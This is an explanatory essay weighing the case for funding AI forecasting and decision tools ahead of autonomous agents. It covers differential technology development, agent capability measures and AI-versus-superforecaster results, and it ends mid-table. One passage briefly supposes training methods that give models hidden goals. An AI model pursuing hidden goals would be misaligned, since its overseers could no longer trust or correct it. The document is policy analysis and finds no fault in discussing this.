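# Developing AI tools for human reasoning ahead of autonomous agents

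## What the proposal is

Supporters of developing AI tools for human reasoning ahead of autonomous agents want money, talent and computing power to go first to systems that help people forecast, check facts, deliberate and decide, rather than to systems that act on their own. They include AI researchers, funders and economists. Many expect advanced AI to confront governments and companies with hard decisions at short notice, and hope that better tools would help people make fewer bad ones. Modest supporters want more and better forecasting products, while radical ones want the world to stop short of building highly capable, general, autonomous AI.

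### Tools and agents

An augmentation tool is an AI product whose output informs a person, who then judges and acts. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one.

Suppose a health ministry must decide within a month whether to buy a new vaccine against a respiratory virus, before the manufacturer has published the results of its final trial. An official asks an augmentation tool how likely the trial is to succeed, how far the virus will probably spread in the coming winter, and how many hospital admissions a million doses would prevent. The tool returns probabilities, sources and the assumptions that matter most. A committee debates the answer, gives the winter forecast less weight because the country's surveillance data are poor, and orders six million doses instead of ten.

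With an autonomous agent, the ministry sets a goal (enough vaccine for everyone over 65, within a fixed budget) and grants access to its email and procurement systems. The agent gathers the same evidence and makes the same forecast. It then writes to three manufacturers, negotiates the price, places the order and books the deliveries, and the officials read about all this afterwards in a log.

The same model could produce an equally good forecast in both cases. The cases differ in who turns the forecast into an order and in how many steps pass between human decisions. An agent that drafted the contract and then waited for a signature would fall somewhere in between, which is one reason people disagree about how to classify real products. AI forecasters and fact-checkers are epistemic tools, a narrower class of augmentation tools used to find out what is true or likely.

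### Four ways to change the order of development

Differential technological development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it. Someone who favours it might want vaccine platforms to mature before methods for engineering viruses do, without opposing progress in general.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, narrowed this idea to AI itself. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) separate applications (particular uses of AI) from paradigms (ways of building it). One can speed up applications or paradigms that look helpful, or slow down those that look dangerous. This gives four quadrants, each shown here with an example.

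| | Applications | Paradigms |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | Build an AI forecaster or a negotiation aid sooner than the market would | Do impressive work with a more transparent design, so that other developers take it up |
| Slow down | Discourage investors from backing a risky product, such as an automated hacking service | Tax or regulate a training method that seems likely to give models hidden goals |

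Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, is the fullest statement of the proposal. It calls for faster work on three kinds of application. The first is epistemic tools, such as forecasters and fact-checkers. The second helps groups coordinate, for instance by automating parts of a negotiation or checking that parties keep to a treaty. The third addresses specific dangers through AI-assisted safety research, information security or screening for pandemic pathogens. Cotton-Barratt's later Forethought piece, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), develops the idea across collective epistemics, personal decision support, strategic awareness, coordination and assurance.

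Forethought prefers acceleration to delay for two reasons. First, slowing a technology means opposing people who want it, while almost nobody objects to a better fact-checker. Second, one team can build a tool without anyone's agreement, but if it talks one investor out of a risky product, another may back it instead. Forethought is more hesitant about advancing paradigms. Early choices there could shape what everyone builds later, but very rich companies often create the dominant designs, and advancing a paradigm may speed up AI in general more than advancing a single application.

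These quadrants do not line up with the division between tools and agents, so a person can support everything in the top row of the table and still build agents. Forethought's own example of a safer paradigm is a kind of agent that consists of a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and sequence of steps. Forethought prefers it to an agent trained end to end because people can follow more of what it does. Automated safety research, one of the applications, would probably also need systems that work through many steps alone.

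The physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposals fall mainly in the bottom right. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Keep The Future Human*, he asks developers not to build AI that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable, and to build what he calls "Tool AI" instead. His term is broader than "augmentation tool" as defined above. It includes a bot that bids in auctions on its own, because it is neither general nor especially capable. He also wants large public programmes for secure and verifiable systems, which puts part of his case in the top row.

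*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) urges researchers to favour "human-agent systems", in which people supply context, correct errors and take over when the stakes are high. This is a call to speed up a paradigm, since it concerns how developers structure systems across many uses. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the labour economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google address the design of particular products, asking for AI that collaborates with doctors, teachers, lawyers and builders where it cannot yet replace them. Their proposal comes closest to the top left, though they are concerned more with expertise and work than with catastrophe.

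### The weak claim and the strong claim

This literature contains two claims, often in the same paragraph. The weak claim is that people should build more AI reasoning tools than they are on course to build. The strong claim is that these tools should be built before autonomous agents, or instead of them.

Evidence for building reasoning tools need not support holding back agents, or vice versa. If officials forecast better with an AI forecaster, that supports the weak claim, but it is no reason to hold back agents, which the same officials might also find useful. If an agent causes a serious accident, that supports restraint with agents but doesn't show whether a tool would improve anyone's judgment. To get from the weak claim to the strong one, an advocate has to show that tools and agents compete for the same scarce resources, or that it matters which comes first.

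Forethought makes an ambitious version of the weak claim. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now, and that more than half might reasonably do so later. They also want some risky developments slowed, but consider that work less promising and less neglected.

Autor and Manyika also end up closer to the weak claim, since they answer "both" when asked whether to automate or collaborate. Their argument rests on how each kind of product fails. An automation tool such as an automatic transmission has to work almost every time, while a collaboration tool such as a stethoscope is useful even though it can't give a diagnosis by itself. Their main example is Air France Flight 447, lost in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and a startled crew with little recent practice at flying by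 hand stalled an aircraft that was otherwise sound. They contrast the autopilot with the heads-up display, a transparent screen that projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight. The display doesn't fly the plane, so the pilot is already at the controls if it fails. This is a good argument against automating a job halfway, but it is weaker wherever full automation works. Autor and Manyika expect AI to fall meaningfully short of that for most of the next decade.

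The strong claim in Zou and colleagues' paper comes with an expiry date. They write the usefulness of a system as

U = V · S − C_h − C_e

where V is the value of a completed task, S the success rate, C_h the cost of human involvement and C_e the cost of errors. The best level of human involvement is whichever makes U largest. Take a task worth 100, with invented numbers. An agent alone succeeds 70% of the time and causes errors costing 25, so U is 45. With a person involved at a cost of 10, success rises to 90% and errors fall to 5, so U is 75. Now let the agent improve until it succeeds 95% of the time alone, with errors costing 3. U is then 92, and a person who costs 10 and lifts success only to 97%, with errors of 2, brings it down to 85. The authors accept this consequence and say that the best level of human involvement will fall as AI improves. Their paper is an argument about sequence,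 and how long the sequence lasts depends on how fast agents get better.

Aguirre's version has no such date. He would wait until developers can guarantee safety, and he would allow a system some autonomy only with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe the number. He concedes that waiting would delay cures for disease, but replies that people can still build general autonomous AI later, whereas a disaster from building it too early might be permanent. That reasoning is sound if everyone waits, and Forethought's doubts about slowing things down apply to that condition. Aguirre also admits in a footnote that pushing hard on capability or generality tends to raise autonomy too, so a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent. He suggests training models with weak planning ability, or question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. The second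 suggestion would be a problem for the ministry, which is asking whether to buy the vaccine.

### How capable agents are now

The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that in May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, about two working days, and that METR warned measurements at that level are noisy. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, so the best agents of late 2026 have probably passed 16 hours.

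The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off, so a horizon measured at 16 hours could actually be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours.

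A larger caveat is that METR's suite long consisted of software problems that a program could score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that much real work has unclear goals and no agreed test of success. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, cites data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on real research work than the benchmark implies.

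A model's weak judgment is a reason to keep people in charge of decisions like the vaccine purchase, as advocates of tools want. But a model that is poor at assessing arguments also gives poor advice about them, so the weakness is a problem for tools as well as for autonomous agents.

### The chain from funding to effect

Supporters who hope that reasoning tools will make the arrival of advanced AI safer depend on five links.

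1. Someone pays for a tool.
2. The tool arrives earlier than it would have without that money.
3. The people who make the relevant decisions adopt it.
4. Their judgment improves as a result.
5. The better judgment changes the trajectory of AI, because it comes before the dangerous capabilities it is meant to help with.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. A foundation might pay for the ministry's forecaster, only for a company to release an equally good one six weeks later. The forecaster might arrive early but go unused because procurement rules forbid it. The committee might consult it every week and become more confident without becoming more accurate. Or the committee might make good decisions about vaccines while people who have never used the tool make the decisions that shape AI.

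If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 33% of the time. If one link had only a 10% chance, the figure would drop to 4%. These numbers are illustrative, and a link can hold partially, since a tool can arrive somewhat earlier or help somewhat. A small chance of success may still justify the expense if the tool is cheap and the stakes are very high. But strong evidence for one link, such as a forecaster's excellent record, cannot make up for another link that fails.

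The weak claim can hold even if the last step in the chain fails. A ministry that buys the right amount of vaccine benefits whether or not the course of AI changes, although that benefit is more a reason for ordinary public spending than for a priority in AI safety. The strong claim requires more than the chain. Someone must also hold agents back or move resources from agents to tools, and the benefit must exceed that of any useful work those agents would have done.

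## Why the order in which capabilities arrive could matter

The last step in the argument is that people have to be using a reasoning tool before the danger it could help with appears. The idea that anyone can influence the order in which technologies arrive is more than twenty years old, and at first it was as much about germs and nanotechnology as about AI.

### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

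The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, whatever the law says, and a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could kill everyone. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnological and biological weapons to be ready before the weapons spread. He considered a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country makes it.

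Bostrom's list of technologies worth having early includes both superintelligence and intelligence augmentation, which is close to what supporters of reasoning tools want. He reasoned that humanity will eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and help against other threats. So the idea that order matters doesn't by itself favour tools over agents. Supporters of building tools first also need a premise about which makes the other safer.

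Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast the idea as advice for governments and research funders. They cited the precedent of clean energy, which governments and companies advanced ahead of other technologies to limit climate change. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, sorts the helpful technologies into three kinds in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as code locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies protect people without changing the risky technology, and substitutes deliver the same benefit at less risk.

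*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink and his co-authors, relies on the premises that people can anticipate a technology's effects and that they can change its timing. It finds only that both are sometimes true. The original version called the idea a "principle" of responsible innovation, and a revised version calls it a "consideration".

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider audience in November 2023 with his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) quotes the essay's main premises. Buterin held that technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade of delay would be very harmful. He thought the pursuit of profit alone would not lead technology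 in the right direction, and he made an exception to his optimism for AI, which might overtake human mental abilities. He also claimed that places where defence is easier than attack, such as Switzerland, tend to be freer. He called his programme "d/acc", for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration.

In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves, citing the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid is airborne. He also argues that holding technology back is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. On AI, he supports the strong claim and recommends building "AI-as-tools rather than AI-as-highly-autonomous-agents" for now.

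Parts of this thinking are now conventional. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI tools that favour defenders among its most urgent research directions on cyber misuse. Such a tool can find a flaw in a power station's software and help engineers patch it before an attacker gets in. A reasoning tool helps less directly, because it has to change what somebody decides.

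### Three paths to advanced AI

*The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, 2025), by Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, applies the argument to the effects of AI itself and sketches three hypothetical paths for AI.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI research very fast. Governments then face superintelligent agents while their institutions are still roughly what they are today. If this is the path we are on, Forethought thinks preparation should concentrate on automating safety research and perhaps on a coordinated slowdown.

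On the "turbocharged economy" path, agents that handle increasingly large tasks drive growth in many industries. Some people become immensely rich and many lose their jobs. An intelligence explosion comes later, after society has learned by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability. Legal frameworks for agents and a healthy balance of power matter more on this path.

On the "epistemics first" path, AI first becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Forethought compares it more to background infrastructure than to a tool someone picks up for a particular job. Agents arrive later and connect to this infrastructure. People who use the right systems would then understand their strategic situation better than anyone can today, and could avoid blunders that would otherwise be likely.

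Forethought argues that the order matters because early changes affect who holds power, what people believe about AI and what help is available when the next change comes. If AI negotiation aids and forecasters are already in daily use, a government facing superintelligence can draw on them. Forethought also thinks people today have unusual leverage over early changes, because nobody else can work on those changes in time, near-term predictions are easier, and later problems will attract more attention and a great deal of AI labour. In a post about the article, Lizka Vaintrob warns that people who plan as if superhuman AI will arrive in a world otherwise like today's may find most of their preparation worthless.

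This argument supports studying the order more strongly than it supports any particular order. On the turbocharged path, agents come early, but people still become equipped to handle them by living with them. On the epistemics path, Forethought acknowledges that the new infrastructure might manipulate people instead of informing them. Forethought also says it is more confident that the order matters than it is in its tentative view of that order.

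### An illustrative race

Forethought argues that slightly speeding up the development of a remedy could make it arrive before the danger it addresses. Whether it would depends on how close the two arrival dates are and whether speeding up the remedy also brings the danger forward.

Suppose experts expect a dangerous capability, such as AI that can help a small group design a pandemic virus, in month 18. They expect a tool that would help governments respond wisely in month 20. Both dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 months. The probability that the tool comes first is

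P = Φ((D − T) / σ), with σ = 6 · √(2(1 − ρ))

where D and T are the expected dates of the danger and the tool, σ is the standard deviation of the gap between them, ρ is their correlation, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If the dates are independent, σ is about 8.5 months. If they correlate at 0.8, it falls to about 3.8.

| Chance that the tool comes first | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.8 |
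|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41% | 30% |
| Tool 3 months earlier | 55% | 60% |
| Tool 3 months earlier, danger 1 month earlier | 50% | 50% |
| Tool needs 6 months of adoption, no intervention | 17% | 2% |
| Tool needs 6 months of adoption, arrives 3 months earlier | 28% | 9% |

A three-month speed-up adds about 14 percentage points when the dates are independent and about 30 when they correlate. The effect is larger when they correlate because anything that shifts both dates equally, such as a new frontier model arriving a year late, does not change the gap between them. The remaining uncertainty comes from factors specific to each, such as a missing dataset for the tool or a practical obstacle to the attack, and three months is large compared with it.

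AI's defensive and offensive capabilities are plausibly highly correlated. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which classifies what tips AI towards attack or defence, notes that the same raw capabilities improve both threat detection and automated cyberattacks. Time also matters more when progress is fast. At METR's estimated doubling time, the length of tasks that agents can handle grows by about 60% every three months.

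But correlation helps only when the expected dates are close. The last two rows of the table assume that a tool does no good until officials have spent six months buying it, testing it and learning to trust it. With correlated dates, the same three-month speed-up then raises the chance of being ready in time from 2% to 9%, because chance variation rarely closes the wider gap. In an interview about the proposal, Vaintrob repeatedly raised concerns about adoption and suggested improving platforms that people already use.

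### Whether earlier tools would reduce risk

The table assumes that people are safer if the tool comes first, which is uncertain even for direct defences. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that attack may be easier than defence in some fields, so a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat of retaliation won't protect anyone once terrorists have the same capabilities, so defenders would need a defence against each kind of attack.

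This objection only partly applies to reasoning tools, since good judgment helps against more than one weapon. A government that sees a threat coming can restrict access to dangerous materials or negotiate with rivals, even if no cure exists. But such tools reduce risk only indirectly.

Sandberg thinks a technical fix works best when it acts directly on the cause of the problem and people can judge its success by uncontroversial criteria. His clearest example is new encryption methods that withstand quantum computers. Quantum computers would break nearly all encryption in use today, and the new methods remove that specific weakness. By contrast, an AI forecasting tool's effect on safety depends on what a minister does with its forecast and what rivals do next. Sandberg thinks technologies with many indirect effects, especially general-purpose ones, are poor candidates for this strategy.

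A forecasting tool that helps an aggressor plan as much as it helps a ministry prepare would be neutral by Bostrom's standard, so it would matter a great deal who gets it first. A commenter on Vaintrob's post imagined an authoritarian government getting a superior strategic tool before anyone else and using it to make its power permanent, without misleading its citizens. Vaintrob agreed that access and adoption matter in addition to the kind of application.

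Forethought also accepts that coordination tools could help a small group take power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents. Its article on the three paths proposes measuring which tools are trustworthy and promoting those. This would help against tools that mislead their users, but would do little to stop people from using accurate tools to do harm.

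### Whether anyone can choose the order

Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that, unless scientific effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. The conjecture leaves open the order in which these capabilities arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have spared the New World its great epidemics. He also describes inventions, such as semaphore, that people could have built long before they did. Other technologies have strict prerequisites, such as the telescope, which needed clear glass.

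Each AI application also requires a sufficiently capable underlying model. If useful strategic advice required a more capable model than dangerous hacking, no amount of preparation would make the advice available first. Forethought thinks products with obvious commercial value could be brought forward by perhaps a few weeks or months, and neglected ones by many months or even years, but it does not expect to bring any key application forward by decades. Funders can prepare the data, scaffolding and users so that a tool arrives as soon as models allow, though markets and better models may soon erode the lead.

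People must also know what to prepare. Early on, a technology is easy to steer but people don't yet understand its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. Sandberg illustrates how badly foresight can fail with the case of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his results secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

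Sandberg considers foresight more reliable when a danger follows from a technology's defining features, when progress is smooth, or when the technology spreads slowly. Some AI risks meet these conditions, such as better scams from language models that write better. Forethought proposes concentrating on the nearest changes and studying the likely sequence more carefully. The nearest changes are easier to predict, but the argument for reasoning tools also requires some idea of the later dangers, because the tools have to help with those.

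### The cost of faster general progress

Work on a tool could also bring the danger sooner. Forethought distinguishes applications peripheral to AI research from those closer to its centre. It expects an automated negotiator, a peripheral application, to have a very small net effect on the pace of AI progress. Such a tool might add a little to hype and investment, which would speed progress up, or draw talented people away from other AI work, which would slow it down. Automated research is closer to the centre, because progress on automating one field may help to automate others. For such cases, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the application early against the better preparation that slower general progress would allow.

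The table shows one part of this cost. If a three-month speed-up of the tool also brings the danger forward by a month, the correlated chance rises to 50% instead of 60%. The other part is that people lose a month of every other kind of preparation. Treating these as simple quantities, the work reduces risk on balance only if

ΔP · B > m · c

where ΔP is the rise in the probability that the tool comes first, B is how much having it first lowers the probability of disaster, m is the number of months lost, and c is the added probability of disaster for each lost month. In the correlated case with a month of spillover, ΔP is about 20 percentage points. If having the tool first would lower the probability of disaster by 5 percentage points (another invented number), the benefit is 1 point. The project is then worth it only if the lost month adds less than 1 point of risk.

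The value of a month's delay also varies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence reduces total risk as long as another year of safety research removes more danger than other technologies add in that year. After that point, further delay increases total risk. Someone who thinks safety research is progressing well will therefore want to avoid spillover from reasoning tools to autonomous agents much more than someone who expects engineered pandemics soon and thinks superintelligence would prevent them.

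Forethought asks the right question but gives no estimate for either side of the comparison. It also doesn't say whether an AI forecaster counts as a tool for human reasoning or as a step toward autonomous agents. Finding evidence, weighing it and revising a conclusion are useful to both officials and autonomous agents, so improving these skills in the model itself may advance agents more than building a better interface would.

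### Speeding up tools or slowing down agents

Forethought prefers speeding up beneficial AI tools because doing so provokes less opposition and needs nobody's permission. Sandberg explains the second advantage through the "unilateralist's curse". If ten groups can each release a harmful technology, only one has to misjudge the harm for it to be released. The same logic helps beneficial projects, since a tenth funder can still pay for a good forecasting tool that nine others rejected. But this works only if the tenth funder is right. An overconfident funder could pay for a tool that mostly accelerates dangerous systems, and the nine who saw the problem couldn't prevent it.

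The strategy could still face significant opposition. Sandberg warns that it fails where people believe that one side's gain is another's loss. If tools and agents compete for the same computing power, asking for more tools also means asking for fewer agents, and the companies building agents will treat it that way. This conflict is mostly avoidable under the weak claim but not under the strong one.

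Efforts to slow technology down have also succeeded more often than Forethought's preference might suggest. Nielsen thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and cites asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can impose and enforce a ban. The most powerful AI models meet only the first condition. Training them takes huge data centres, but many companies and governments want them.

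Buterin changed his position on this question between his 2023 and 2025 essays. The criticism of the first essay that he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who pointed out that defences might take decades while superintelligence might be six years away. He responded in the second by proposing legal liability, ideally for users first. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running.

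Delaying the danger by a month affects the order as much as bringing the tool forward by a month, and a pause could gain far more months than most speed-ups. In the example with correlated dates and six months of adoption, delaying only the danger by a year would raise the chance of being ready from 2% to 85%. Buterin's pause would slow the tool too, because it would also take computing power from tool developers. If it delayed both arrivals equally, their order would stay the same, but officials would have an extra year to adopt the tools that already existed.

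## Tools for forecasting

An AI forecaster takes a question about the future and returns a probability. It is the easiest epistemic tool to grade, because the outcome eventually becomes known. As of late 2026, the best systems forecast about as well as the best people on the questions researchers have tested. There is much less evidence that they help users make better decisions.

### How an AI forecaster works

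Most AI forecasters are scaffolds around one or more frontier models. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether its vaccine will succeed in the final trial.

The system, or the official using it, first turns this into a question that events can settle, such as "Will the manufacturer announce by 31 March that the vaccine met the main goal of its final trial?" A resolution rule names the source that decides the answer and covers awkward cases, such as a company that publishes only partial results. In a survey by the forecasting platform Metaculus, people who build forecasting bots reported that misread rules had caused catastrophic misses. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts made by people, found that AI is also poor at writing such questions. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes trials in which AI systems wrote questions that relied on data that didn't exist.

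The system then searches for evidence. If developers are testing it on past events, they have to limit the search to pages from before the forecast date, since a later article might contain the answer. Even with a careful limit, the answer may be available to the system if a website updated an old page after the event, or if the model finished training after the event and its training data included the outcome.

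Next the system looks for a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. If 70% of comparable vaccines passed their final trials, the forecast starts at 70% and moves up or down based on the details of the vaccine in question. In its standard prompt, Metaculus asks its own bots for the time remaining, the result if nothing changes, and a short scenario leading to each answer. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly.

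Most systems make several estimates and combine them. Suppose five estimates about a vaccine are 70%, 74%, 78%, 80% and 95%, and the last is mistakenly based on an older vaccine. The median is 78%, and would still be 78% if the last estimate were 99%. Adding estimates helps only if they are good. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, teams of the best two to ten bots did about equally well, while much larger teams did worse.

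Finally, the developers correct the system's calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it puts at 80% happen about 80% of the time. A common correction is

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

where p is the original forecast, p′ is the corrected one, and a and b come from the system's past record. If the record shows that forecasts are too timid, a might be 1.2 and b zero, which would move 78% to 82%.

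Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how a system from the startup FutureSearch forecast whether a new philanthropic project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. Its rationale was that the biology, the approval process and public adoption would all have to go well. The forecast was quick and fairly persuasive, but nobody can score it until 2040.

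The scaffold matters more now than it did in 2025. In the second quarter of that year, a Metaculus bot with a single prompt and no elaborate scaffold finished 2nd out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of this kind finished 18th out of 173. Hobbyists built seven of that season's top ten bots.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is

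(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can reduce only the first part. The second is luck, so researchers need many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them into an index. According to Epoch AI, a perfect forecaster scores 100% on this index and an uninformed guess scores 50%. Metaculus compares two teams by taking 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a bot team scores −1 against a human team if it gave the correct answer about 1% less probability, for example 59.4% instead of 60%.

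### Accuracy in late 2026

AI forecasting tools are usually compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

AI is quickly approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

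Metaculus tournaments provide the cleanest comparison, because bots and Pros forecast the same events before they happen. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring 2026 tournament, in which bots answered 297 scored questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only the questions the Pros didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots were chosen. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the next round in December.

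| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | Statistically significant Pro win? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest gap is tiny, but either team could have been somewhat better, since the 95% confidence interval in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Individual Pros did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

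The answers could not have leaked, because they didn't exist yet when the bots made their forecasts. Metaculus also hid the Pros' forecasts and opened each question to bots for only 90 minutes. Bots could still have looked up the odds on a public prediction market if one covered the same question.

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI also won a public contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. This is weaker evidence than the tournaments because a Cup season has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten notes, and with that many entrants the winner is probably lucky as well as good. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting startup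 Preseen, likened recent Cup results to exhibition matches.

ForecastBench has many more questions but a weaker comparison with humans. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half are generated automatically from data such as share prices and conflict records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from xAI, Google DeepMind and the startup Cassi were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

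The superforecasters had last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions. The Institute adjusts for this statistically and warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the 2024 forecasts a frozen baseline. The company also objected that the superforecasters had worked under severe time pressure and without teams, although research has found that working in teams makes them more accurate. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but both objections are fair. Good Judgment's earlier evidence of a large human lead on market questions is out of date.

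A subtler problem is that ForecastBench showed forecasters the market price on each market question. *The Copier Line*, a forum post by Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with the price and found that 442 did significantly worse than copying it would have. None clearly beat the price after correcting for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The Institute's own baseline models scored about 52 on the index without the price and 68 with it, while copying would have scored 71. The superforecasters saw the price too, so the comparison with them may be fair. But an organisation shouldn't expect the benchmark's accuracy on a question that has no market, and the ministry's question probably would not have one.

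Some traders have made money by using AI to bet against market prices. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi had gained 6% since June, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. We hear more from traders who make money than from those who lose it. These gains could also be consistent with ForecastBench's results, because traders can choose the few questions where they think the price is most wrong, whereas ForecastBench scores every question.

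Leaked answers are a bigger concern in tests on past events. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that scored 71.0 on 400 past ForecastBench questions, against 70.9 for the superforecaster median. This agrees with the live results but would be weak evidence alone, because a few leaked answers could produce a 0.1-point lead.

AI has roughly matched top forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Good Judgment points out that some ForecastBench questions run for up to ten years, but those resolved so far are mostly short-range. Decisions about advanced AI often depend on longer forecasts, for which neither people nor AI have much of a track record.

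### Forecasting with an AI assistant

An accurate AI forecaster helps a person only if the person uses its answers well. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Philipp Schoenegger and co-authors, 2024) tested this by having 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the option of consulting an AI assistant. One group got GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another got a version made to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group got a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

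Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved accuracy by 24–28% compared with the control group, so the poor assistant helped about as much as the good one. However, one unusual question heavily influenced this result. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

It is hard to tell from this experiment why people improved. The poor assistant could still provide a lot of information about the world, and arguing with it might have made people think harder. Every group had AI assistance, so the experiment measured the benefit of a strong model over a weak one, not the benefit of assistance itself. The assistants' forecasts were also much less accurate than those of 2026 systems. As AI forecasts improve, people's willingness to rely on them matters more.

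Suppose a vaccine's true chance of success is 0.8. An official thinks it is 0.6, and the AI's estimate is 0.75. The official averages the two to get 0.675.

| Forecast | Probability | Expected Brier score |
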